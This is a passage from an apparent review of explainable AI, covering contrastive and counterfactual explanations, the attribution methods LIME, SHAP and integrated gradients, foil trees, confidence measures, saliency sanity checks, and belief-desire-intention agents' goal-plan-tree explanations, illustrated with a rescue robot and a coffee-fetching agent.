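People mentioned purposes even when nobody asked for them. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to". This is a rough measure, because the researchers' list of phrases also included "have to", which doesn't always express a purpose. Raters saw no detectable difference in purpose between answers from writers who thought a human was driving and answers from those who thought a computer was. The Bayes factor was 0.02, so the data were about 50 times as likely if there was no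 difference than if there was one.

This supports de Graaf and Malle's claim about how people explain machines, but it is weaker evidence about what people want to hear from machines. All the raters answered questions about a "self-driving car", so the study did not test whether they would judge the same explanations differently for a human driver.

The ratings also favour answers about purpose less than the study's title might suggest. These answers scored slightly higher than answers about changes to the scene (a regression coefficient of 0.09), but so did answers about what influenced the car (0.10). The best predictor of a high rating was how much the raters thought an answer mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever question the writer was answering. Most answers (73%) contained at least two types of explanation.

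Answers about changes to the scene may have scored low partly because of the task. The writers described how to make the car do something else, but the raters judged their answers as explanations of what it did.

Earlier experiments had favoured this type of answer. In one, Celar and Byrne showed people an algorithm's predictions of whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. People were more satisfied with the explanation that the person would have been under the limit after three units than with the explanation that five units had put them over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may treat a self-driving car as an agent but not a simple algorithm like this one. The contrast also fits the division between predictions and actions, since the alcohol program makes a prediction and the car acts. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that this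 explains their different results.

### "Why this instead of that?" and "what if?"

Miller's review found that people's why-questions are usually contrastive. People want to know why something surprising happened instead of what they expected. The IBM designers had noticed the same pattern, and several were frustrated that the available methods answered "why" but not "why not". Those who worked with text models could highlight the words behind a prediction, but this didn't explain why the model had made an error. Part of the difficulty is that the model often has no access to the foil, which is the outcome the user expected.

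A foil may also be vague. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) gives the example of someone who asks why a plan leaves out an action, where the foil is every plan that contains that action. If the person only asks "why this plan?", the foil is every other plan. A good answer lets the person verify that the planner would not have produced the foil for this problem, or that the foil is no better than the chosen plan by a measure such as cost.

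Winikoff distinguishes contrastive questions, which compare something the agent did with an alternative, from counterfactual questions, which are about something it did not do. "Why did you drive to the shape instead of finishing the route?" is contrastive, and "What would you have done if the score had been 0.4?" is counterfactual. If the robot recorded its preference for reaching a casualty, someone can answer the first question from its log. The log has no entry for a score that never occurred, so to answer the second they would have to rerun the decision with that score, much as Debrief reran its simulated pilot's decisions.

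Contrastive and counterfactual questions are easy to confuse because a contrastive question can have a counterfactual answer. If the rescuer asks why the label was "person" and not "rock", one answer is that it would have been "rock" if the surface had been cooler. The 2021 guide by Liao and colleagues recommends this kind of answer for "why not" questions about predictions.

A counterfactual about an action can give either its cause or its reason, depending on what the counterfactual changes. For the car that stopped for pedestrians, "If they had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" gives the cause, while "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit them" gives the reason. In Gyevnar and colleagues' experiment, the question about changes to the scene called for the first type, which may also help explain why the answers received low ratings.

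### Does talk of reasons mislead?

One objection to explaining robots this way is that it ascribes mental states they may not have. If the rescue robot reports that it wants to reach injured people, it has that goal in its program but may feel no concern for anyone. A rescuer who takes "wants" literally might expect the robot to stop for any casualty it passes, even when it is carrying supplies and has no plan for stopping.

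The usual reply is that people attribute mental states to robots anyway, as the plain descriptions of the blue car suggest by mentioning purposes. These guesses can be wrong and, as Anjomshoae and colleagues warn, sometimes dangerous. On this view, the robot should at least state the right goal and belief, because people may assume wrong ones if it doesn't.

This is a good argument for giving an explanation, but it doesn't make every statement about a robot's reasons true. If a BDI agent reports "I believed someone was at square 14", an engineer can check the statement against the agent's stored beliefs. If a robot with no stored beliefs reports the same thing, the engineer needs other evidence that it is true. People's choice of words also proves less than it seems to. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that people say a car doesn't want to start without necessarily thinking it has a mind.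 That makes the objection less worrying, but it also means that people's descriptions of the blue car don't show what they believed about it.

On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them reliably predicts what it does, even if it has no stored entry for them. Even by that standard, a robot that drives past casualties whenever it is carrying supplies does not simply want to reach injured people, and its explanation should mention the exception.

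The table puts the questions to the rescue robot, with the evidence that would answer each of them.

| Question | About | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you label the shape "person"? | Prediction | How far the score falls when someone blanks out each patch of the picture and heat readings |
| Why "person" and not "warm rock"? | Prediction | The colours and temperatures that separate the two labels in the model |
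| What would have changed the label? | Prediction | Reruns of the model on altered pictures |
| How sure are you? | Prediction | The score of 0.8, and how often the model was right when it gave similar scores before |
| Would a similar picture get the same label? | Prediction | The model's labels for other pictures of the same heap and of similar objects |
| What did you learn from? | Prediction | A description of the training pictures, including how many showed loose clothing |
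| Why did you leave the route? | Action | The goal of reaching injured people and the belief that one was at square 14 |
| Why didn't you finish the route first? | Action | The recorded preference for reaching a person over finishing the route |
| Why is the detour better than my plan? | Action | The expected time, battery use and benefit of both plans |
| Why can't you go through the gully? | Action | The tilt limit and the measured slope, or proof that the robot could not get out again |
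| Why do you need to replan? | Action | The condition that the plan relied on and the reading that contradicts it, such as a blocked path |
| Why don't you need to replan, although you are late? | Action | The time left before the delay would make a later step impossible |
| What would you have done if the score had been 0.4? | Action that did not happen | A rerun of the decision with that score |

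## How is a prediction explained from its input data?

The main methods for explaining a prediction all compare the model's output for the real input with its output for altered inputs. Local surrogate models, Shapley values and gradient-based saliency use this comparison to score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. These scores are called feature attributions. A counterfactual explanation instead gives an altered input that would have led to a different output.

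A stripped-down version of the rescue robot's model makes the differences easy to see. It has only two features, warmth (A) and a person-like outline (B), and the picture in question has both. (It is a clearer picture than the one that scored 0.8.)

| Features present | Score for "person" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.9 |

Warmth and the outline together raise the score by 0.7, and an attribution method has to divide that rise between them. Warmth alone adds 0.3, the outline alone adds 0.2, and combining them adds a further 0.2. The obvious method, removing each feature in turn to see how far the score falls, counts that further 0.2 twice. The score falls by 0.5 without warmth and by 0.4 without the outline, which totals 0.9 instead of 0.7.

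### LIME and local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A black box may be too complicated to describe as a whole, but its behaviour close to one particular input may be simple enough for a short formula. LIME finds such a formula, called a local surrogate model, in five steps:

1. It divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In a text, the pieces are words.
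2. It makes many copies of the picture and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the score.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the scores, with one number for each patch and a limit on how many patches can have a number other than zero.

Those numbers are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

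Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the copies. For each copy z, f(z) is the black box's score, z′ is the list of patches that remain, g(z′) is the simple model's estimate and π(z) is the weight. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complicated formulas.

For the robot, suppose that the original picture has a weight of 1, each copy with one feature missing has 1/2, and the copy with both missing has 1/4. The best fit is then 0.111 + 0.433A + 0.333B, where A and B are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. This gives about 0.88 for the original picture, slightly below the true 0.9, because no linear formula can match all four scores. The coefficients also depend on the weights. With equal weights, the coefficients are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, and they approach 0.5 and 0.4 as the weight of the copy with both features missing shrinks towards zero.

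Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to show which words they used, at most ten for each book or DVD review. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those words. LIME also revealed a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with about 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. The classifier relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them in the atheism group. Its accuracy on websites about the two subjects was only 57.3%.

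LIME can't explain some kinds of behaviour. If a model calls every sepia photograph "retro", greying out patches won't reveal the reason, because the colour is in every patch. If a model's scores curve sharply even close to the input, no linear formula will be faithful, although LIME can measure how well its formula fits the copies and show the user the result.

Because the copies are random, a second run can also give different numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, since distant copies have little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that can undermine confidence in the explanation and even in the model.

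### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. They deal with the double counting by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each feature's contribution.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Warmth gets 0.4 and the outline gets 0.3, which sum to the rise of 0.7. Each feature keeps what it adds by itself, and the extra 0.2 from the combination goes half to each. The general formula for feature i is

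φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds when the features in S are already there. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. With two features it is always 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a method called SHAP on these values. They showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction by adding up one number per feature, and they proved that only Shapley values give such a sum all three of these properties:

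- Local accuracy: the numbers, added to the starting score, equal the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its number does not fall.

LIME's formula for the robot lacked local accuracy, since it gave 0.88 instead of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would repair this. With M features, a copy that keeps s of them should have the weight

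(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. For the copies with no features or all of them, the bottom line is zero and the weight is infinite, which forces the formula through 0.2 and 0.9. The two remaining copies have equal weights, and the best fit is 0.2 + 0.4A + 0.3B. LIME with these weights, and without the penalty for complexity, therefore yields Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee call this version Kernel SHAP.

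The exact calculation is rarely practical because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. A picture with 30 patches has more than a billion, so programs have to estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

Defining what it means for a feature to be absent is harder, because most models can't accept a picture with a hole in it and something has to fill the gap. SHAP's definition uses the average score over inputs that share the features still present. In practice, programs often assume that features vary independently and fill the gap with values from other examples. But warmth and a human outline tend to occur together, because living people have both. Treating them as independent produces pictures such as a person at the temperature of cold stone. The training data may contain nothing like this, but the model's score for such a picture still counts towards the explanation.

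### Gradients and saliency maps

Neural networks allow a shortcut, because the calculations used to train them can also produce the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. A basic saliency map colours each pixel according to this rate.

This method can give an important input no credit, because a score may stop rising once the evidence is strong enough. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, x. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although it alone raised the output.

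Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline that contains no evidence, such as an all-black picture, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by how far the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, F is the network's score, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, x moves 2 units and the average gradient is 0.5, so its attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise in the score. The attributions always add up to the real input's score minus the baseline's score.

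To apply this to the robot, we need scores for intermediate amounts of warmth and outline. We can use the formula 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.2b + 0.2ab, which matches the four known scores, where a is the amount of warmth and b is the amount of outline, each from 0 to 1. The gradients at the real picture are 0.5 and 0.4, the same double count as before. Their averages along the line from the baseline to the picture are 0.4 and 0.3, which are the Shapley values.

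Integrated gradients also needs much less computation for large inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues say it takes 20 to 300 runs of the network, whereas the Shapley calculation needs 10,000 runs for just one ordering of the pixels in a 100-by-100 picture.

However, the result depends on the baseline. A pixel with the same value in the baseline and the real picture gets zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. With a black baseline, the pixels in a casualty's black trousers would get zero, however much they helped the network recognise a person. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score close to zero, but many pictures could meet that condition.

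For other models, the two methods disagree. Suppose the score equals the smaller of two quantities, which are 1 and 3 in the real input and 0 in the baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first, because it is smaller at every point along the line. Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

This is awkward because each method comes with a proof that it is the only one to satisfy certain axioms. The proofs don't contradict each other, since they use different axioms and consider different kinds of method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. They replace those claims with four new sets of axioms,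 each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. But someone still has to choose the axioms, and a rescuer who wants to know why the robot saw a person has no obvious reason to prefer one set.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation can show the rescuer how much cooler the heap would have had to be for the robot to ignore it, which a score of 0.4 for warmth does not. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter and colleagues, gives these explanations a standard form: the model returned this score because certain variables had certain values, and if they had had these other values, with everything else the same, it would have returned this other score.

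The best counterfactual changes the input as little as possible. To find it, a program looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one and y′ is the output wanted. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The program solves this, raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to the target. The procedure resembles training, except that training adjusts the weights to suit the data, while this adjusts the data and leaves the weights alone.

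The measure of distance, d, decides what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their median. Suppose this is 4°C for surface temperature and 10 points for a redness score. If the label would change to "rock" after 6°C of cooling or after a 30-point drop in redness, the distances are 1.5 and 3, so the program reports the cooling. This measure also tends to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short. Starting the search from different random points can produce several counterfactuals, which is useful if the person can't do anything about the first.

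Wachter and colleagues criticise local surrogate models for giving widely varying estimates of a feature's importance, even for a model with one variable. A counterfactual does not depend on an approximation, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered input. But it shows only one way the output depends on the input. In one of their tests, a network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which is evidence that race affected those predictions. None of the counterfactuals for white students did, but race may still have affected their predictions, since a smaller change to another variable might have been enough to change the output.

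Counterfactuals are harder to use for images. Changes too small for people to see can make a network give a picture an entirely different label, and searching for such changes is much the same as searching for a counterfactual. It might be true that the network would have labelled the heap a rock had 200 pixels been imperceptibly darker, but telling the rescuer so would not help. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues suggested that the altered pictures lie slightly outside the range of real ones, and thought that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable until researchers could describe that range better.

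### Foil trees

PeCoX's perceptual level answers contrastive questions with a foil tree. In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) build it much like a LIME explanation, but with a small decision tree instead of the linear formula.

Suppose the rescuer asks why the robot chose "person" and not "rock". The program collects or generates examples similar to the heap, runs the robot's model on them, and marks each output as "rock" or "not rock". It then trains a tree to reproduce these marks, with more weight on the examples closest to the heap. The tree might have three endpoints, or leaves:

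- not red: rock;
- red and no warmer than 30°C: rock;
- red and warmer than 30°C: not rock.

The heap belongs in the last leaf. The program finds the nearest leaf marked "rock", which is the middle one, and drops redness, the condition that the two leaves share. The remaining condition is the answer. The surface would have to be no warmer than 30°C for the model to predict "rock".

Van der Waa and colleagues tested this on three small datasets about irises, diabetes and heart disease, with four types of model for each. The explanations had 1.33 conditions on average, although the data had up to 13 features. The trees matched the models' outputs with an average F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. For some diabetes cases, the program found no difference between the two classes and so gave no explanation.

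These datasets are far simpler than pictures. The tests always used the second most likely class as the foil, but a user may have a different class in mind. The nearest leaf gives the shortest explanation, but that explanation may be unsound because the leaf may cover only a few examples or misclassify many of them. Van der Waa and colleagues propose a search that also considers a leaf's accuracy, though this makes the explanations longer.

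### Confidence from similar cases

The confidence measure is PeCoX's other perceptual tool. In *ICM* (2018), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues calculate it from a store of past inputs with their true labels. When the model gives a new input x the label y, the confidence is

C(x) = (total weight of stored cases whose true label is y) / (total weight of all stored cases)

Each stored case has the weight exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is its distance from the new input and σ sets how quickly the weight decreases with distance.

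Suppose the robot's team has checked three earlier shapes on foot. One was a heap of clothes at distance 0.5 from the new picture, and the others were people at distances 1 and 2. With σ = 1, the weights are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.14. The robot labels the new picture "person", so its confidence is (0.61 + 0.14) / 1.63, or 0.46. This is below half, even though two of the three shapes were people, because the heap of clothes was the most like the new picture. The 0.46 is based on what the team found when it checked the shapes, whereas the model's own score of 0.8 comes from the same calculation as the label.

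*Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems* (Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2020) changed the scale to run from −1 (the prediction is wrong) to +1 (it is right) and used only the k most similar cases. In the simplest version, the confidence is the number of these cases that support the label minus the number that contradict it, all divided by k. If six of eight similar shapes were people, the confidence in "person" is (6 − 2) / 8, or 0.5, and the robot can give those counts as the reason.

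They also report that the measure was 87% accurate on a network that predicts when a ship will drift out of position. The measure was counted as accurate when the confidence was positive for a correct prediction or negative for a wrong one. In the 2018 paper's test on ship drift, the network's predictions were right 96.59% of the time. If the two tests used comparable data, a display that always showed "confident" would have scored about 97%, which is higher than the measure's score.

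Ship operators understood this measure better than two alternatives, but they preferred one of those alternatives, the network's own output score. They found it hard to judge confidence in their own work, so they expected a good measure of it to be complicated. That expectation has some basis, because the method's quality depends on how well it measures similarity. According to the 2020 paper, a simple distance may not be enough for images, and a learned distance would be harder to explain.

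### Testing the explanations

It is hard to test whether an attribution is faithful. Even in an erasure test, the score may drop only because the altered picture is unlike those the model was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would separate faults in the altered data, the model and the explanation method, so they turned to axioms.

In 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, introduced a test that catches at least some bad methods. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of its predictions should change. Maps from plain gradients did change, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine a late layer's outputs into a coarse heat map. But maps from guided backpropagation stayed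 much the same after the later layers had become random. They looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without a trained network. Guided backpropagation had also failed one of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms in 2017, because it can give zero credit to a feature whose effect has levelled off.

The check can rule out a method, but passing it does not show that a method is faithful. A program that drew a new random map every time would also pass, since its maps would change when the weights did.

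The remaining methods also disagree with each other. *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) cites earlier work showing that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients can give very different attributions for the same prediction. In the robot example, the disagreement is mild. Every method ranks warmth above the outline, but warmth's score ranges from 0.4 to 0.5.

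Bobek and Mozolewski study contradictions between explanations from a single method. Their explainer, LUX, produces an if-then rule for each case. One rule might classify red shapes as people, while another, made for a nearby case, classifies shapes without a head as not people. Each rule can be right about its own case, but they give opposite answers for a red shape with no head. The researchers score how strongly such rules conflict, then add a condition to the rules that are too general.

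Across 1,350 settings on six datasets, this lowered the conflict score by an average of 10.58%, ranging from 5.68% on sonar data to 13.47% on irises. The rules' accuracy rose by only 0.12% on average. Bobek and Mozolewski call this accuracy "predictive fidelity", but they compare the rules with the true labels, not the model's outputs, so it does not show whether the rules are faithful to the model.

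Their second test has a similar problem. They explained a classifier that recognises what a coal-cutting machine is doing, and narrowed any of its rules that contradicted a rule written by experts. The conflict score fell by 69% and accuracy rose by 15%. But if the classifier departs from the experts' reasoning, its users need to know. Narrowing its rules removes the evidence of this, so the explanation becomes more plausible but perhaps less faithful.

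### In defence of the methods

Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because they can measure different things. The robot's score would fall by 0.5 without warmth, while warmth's average contribution over both orders is 0.4. A rescuer who sees only "warmth: 0.4" on a screen has to guess which of these the number measures. This defense works for methods that define exactly what their numbers measure, as Shapley values do. It works less well for LIME when the numbers change because of random sampling or an arbitrary choice of weights.

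Another defence is that an explanation can expose a serious fault without being exact. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The students had all taken a course in machine learning and the fault was glaring, so the result is weak evidence about subtler faults or less expert users. But it supports using these methods to look for errors, because a developer can test a suspicious patch on new pictures. Relying on the exact numbers to justify a decision about a person would need much stronger evidence.

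### When the label is one step in a longer task

All these methods explain one output of one model. The rescue robot's decision also depended on steps before and after that output. If two pictures of the heap, each scored at 0.8, raise the robot's belief to 0.94, an attribution for the second picture leaves out the first picture and the rule that combined the two scores. It also doesn't explain why the camera was pointing at the heap, which resulted from the search route and the robot's earlier movements.

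The foil must also be something the model can output. A foil tree for the image model can compare "person" with "rock", but not driving to the heap with finishing the route. A robot that learned to turn pictures directly into motor commands would not have this limit, and researchers have made saliency maps for game-playing agents of that kind. Such a map can show which pixels raised the score for "turn left", but not what the turn was meant to achieve.

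Counterfactuals apply most broadly because an engineer can treat the whole robot as the model. Wachter and colleagues point out that MYCIN's rules took facts such as the shape of a bacterium as given, whereas a counterfactual still works if the system determines those facts itself. The engineer could give the robot a cooler version of the picture and find that it stays on its route. "If the surface had been 6°C cooler, I would have carried on" would then be a true explanation of the detour, though it doesn't mention the goal of reaching injured people.

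Counterfactuals become difficult to work out over a longer task. A standard counterfactual keeps everything else the same, but if the robot had carried on along its route, its later pictures would have been different too. To find out what the robot would have done ten minutes later, the engineer would need a simulation of the landslide as well as the model.

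## How does an agent explain an action by its beliefs and goals?

The programmers of a BDI agent write down its goals, its plans and the conditions for using each plan, so a program can look up the reasons for an action. Methods for explaining predictions have no such record and must work out what influenced the model. For a BDI agent, deciding which reasons to mention is harder than finding them.

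### How a BDI agent runs

Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, use a toy example, a domestic robot that fetches beer for its owner. Its program is in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. When the owner asks for a beer, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It reads its sensors and messages and updates its beliefs. The request gives it a new goal, that the owner has a beer.
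2. It finds the plans for this goal and checks each plan's condition against its beliefs. The delivery plan requires that there is beer in the fridge and that the owner has not had too much today.
3. It picks a plan whose condition holds and adopts it as an intention.
4. It carries out the plan, which is to go to the fridge, take a beer and bring it to the owner. Some steps, such as going to the fridge, are goals themselves and need plans of their own.
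5. When the plan finishes or fails, the robot removes the goal and records the outcome.

If the owner has had too much, the delivery plan's condition is false. The agent then follows a second plan and sends the owner an apology that mentions the Department of Health.

The software that runs the agent can log all of this without extra work from the programmer. The log entries have readable names, such as "owner has beer", and record the conditions the software tested when it chose the plan. Debrief had to rerun its simulated pilot's decisions to find out which facts mattered, but a BDI agent's plan already lists them.

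### Early patterns

Sado and colleagues describe a model, proposed by Maaike Harbers and colleagues, in which a log records the agent's past actions and mental states. When someone asks about an action, an algorithm selects some of the logged beliefs and goals as the explanation. Harbers worked on virtual training, where explanations can correct trainees who are wrong about what a simulated colleague knows or wants.

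The simplest way for an agent to select what to include in an explanation is to use the same pattern every time. *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, compared three patterns for an agent that makes pancakes. One gives the goal directly above the action, another gives the belief that made the action possible, and the third gives the next goal or action. If the agent mixes the batter by hand, the three explanations might be "I want to make pancake mix", "I do not have a mixer" and "I need to cook the pancakes next".

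Thirty people, ten for each of three patterns, rated explanations of 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness. Explanations that gave the goal above the action scored slightly higher on average, but the best pattern varied with the action, and for three actions it was the next goal. The participants also built their own explanations from parts of the agent's program. These explanations suggested that the goal alone was not enough to explain any of the actions. For a step in a fixed sequence, the explanation also needed the belief that made the step possible. Only ten people rated each pattern, but *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) also found evidence that single-factor explanations are too short.

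Harbers's later explanation pattern combined a goal with an enabling belief, as in "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room". This explains why the agent could get coffee from Ann's machine. If the coffee shop was also open, the explanation doesn't cover why the agent went to Ann instead.

### Goal-plan trees

A goal-plan tree shows all the ways an agent can achieve a goal. The goal is at the top, its subgoals branch out below it, and the actions are at the ends of the branches. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2021) presents a general algorithm that explains any action in such a tree. The algorithm collects desires, beliefs and valuings, the three kinds of reason that Malle found in people's explanations of what they do.

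Their example is an agent that wants coffee. In the version that Winikoff used in 2026, the tree looks like this:

- Get coffee, in one of three ways:
  - If a staff card is available, get kitchen coffee, in this order:
    - get a staff card, in one of two ways:
      - if the agent has its own card, get that;
      - if a colleague is available, get the colleague's;
    - go to the kitchen;
    - get the coffee.
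  - If Ann is in her office, get office coffee: go there, get a pod, get the coffee.
  - If the agent has money, get shop coffee: go there, pay, get the coffee.

The kitchen coffee is free but poor, the office coffee is free and decent, and the shop coffee is good but expensive.

Some goals in a tree require all the branches below them, and others require only one. Winikoff distinguishes five types, because an option the agent did not take can mean different things.

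| Type of goal | What the agent does | What the options it did not take add to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All | Every branch, in any order | Nothing, since it takes every branch |
| Sequence | Every branch, in a fixed order | Nothing, since it takes every branch |
| One | Any branch whose condition holds | A belief for each option that was unavailable, and a valuing for each that was available |
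| Ordered choice | The first branch whose condition holds | A belief for each earlier option, all of which were unavailable |
| Exclusive choice | The only branch whose condition holds | Nothing, since the chosen branch's condition already rules out the others |

### Six reasons for fetching a card

To explain an action, the algorithm starts at the action and works up the tree, collecting reasons by these rules:

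- Desires are the goals above the action. The algorithm leaves out goals that only offer a choice, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee".
- Beliefs include the conditions on the action and on each goal above it. They also include whatever had to be true for the action, or an earlier one, to be possible, unless the agent had brought it about itself. Being at the shop is not a reason for getting coffee there, because the agent walked to the shop in order to get it.
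- Further beliefs and valuings come from the options that the agent did not take, as the table sets out.

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own staff card?" The algorithm finds six factors:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | The goal above the choice of card |
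| I had my own card | The condition for getting that card |
| A staff card was available | The condition for kitchen coffee |
| Ann was not in her office | The condition for office coffee, which was false |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | The other card, which was available |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | The shop, which was available |

Harbers's pattern would include at most the first two or three of these. It would leave out both preferences, although the agent could have borrowed a card or gone to the shop.

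### Preferences, preparations and failures

The explanation "I preferred kitchen coffee" doesn't give the reason for the preference. In the 2021 version, programmers can label each option with its quality, cost and distance, and rank these by importance. The agent can then explain that it chose the kitchen coffee because it was cheaper and closer, even though quality mattered most and the coffee was worse.

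That version can also report that one action prepared for another, if the first brings about something the second needs and the second can only happen after the first. If someone asks why the agent paid at the shop, its explanation includes that it had to pay to get the coffee. Fox and colleagues wanted planners to explain actions in the same way, by naming the later action that an earlier one made possible.

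The algorithm also treats failed attempts as reasons. Suppose the agent sets off for Ann's office to get coffee, but she leaves for a meeting before it arrives, so it goes to the shop instead. If someone asks why it went to the shop, Winikoff and colleagues have it answer that it had money, preferred good coffee to bad, and had tried and failed to get coffee from Ann's machine. Without the failed attempt, the listener would not know why the agent went to the office first.

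All of these make the answer longer, and six reasons are already a lot to give for fetching a card. The 2026 version leaves out preparations and failures, returns to desires, beliefs and valuings, and examines how to shorten the list.

### "Why your own card and not a colleague's?"

Winikoff uses a contrastive question to filter the explanation, keeping only the reasons that separate the agent's action from the foil, the alternative it is compared with. If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", two of the six factors remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using it.

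The filter compares the goals above the two actions. Let A(X) be the set of goals above the action X, and A(F) the set above the foil F. For desires and for conditions on goals, the algorithm now uses only

A(X) \ A(F)

which means the goals above X that are not also above F. For options not taken, it uses the same set plus the lowest goal that the two actions share, since this is where the agent chose between them.

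Both ways of getting a card have the same three goals above them: getting a card, getting kitchen coffee and getting coffee. A(X) \ A(F) is therefore empty, so the explanation omits the desire for kitchen coffee and the belief that a staff card was available, which are equally good reasons for borrowing a card. It keeps the preference between the cards because the lowest shared goal is getting a card. It omits Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop because they belong to an earlier choice, higher in the tree. It keeps the belief that the agent had its own card because that is a condition of the action.

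The filter also drops anything that only made earlier actions possible. Winikoff assumes that people ask about the first action that surprised them, so they must have accepted everything before it. This is reasonable for someone who watched from the start, but a rescuer who first looks at the control screen ten minutes into a search may ask about the latest action because it is the only one they saw.

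How many factors the filter removes depends heavily on the foil. Suppose the person asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" The lowest goal the two actions share is getting coffee, at the top of the tree, so A(X) \ A(F) contains getting a card and getting kitchen coffee. All six factors remain, including two that have nothing to do with the shop: Ann was out, and the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's. The filter picks out the relevant choices but keeps every rejected option at each of them, including options the person did not ask about.

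If the person doesn't name a foil, the algorithm finds every other action the agent could have started with and combines the answers for each. Here, the alternatives are borrowing a card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop, so the answer again contains all six factors.

A foil can also remove the reason that the person needed. In one of Winikoff's examples, a search-and-rescue drone has agreed to guide a responder but flies towards a charging station. The full explanation includes its low battery. The contrastive explanation, with charging as the foil, gives only one reason, that the drone was not yet at the station. It omits the low battery because that is a reason for both flying to the station and charging. But the waiting responder would be asking why the drone flew off instead of guiding them, and would need to know about the battery.

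### A thousand random trees

A filter can only shorten an explanation, and Winikoff measured by how much. A program generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes (goals and actions), up to five levels and up to five branches per goal. He based these limits on the pancake agent's tree, which has 22 nodes. For every action in each tree, the program computed the full explanation and a contrastive one for each possible foil, then counted the factors in each explanation.

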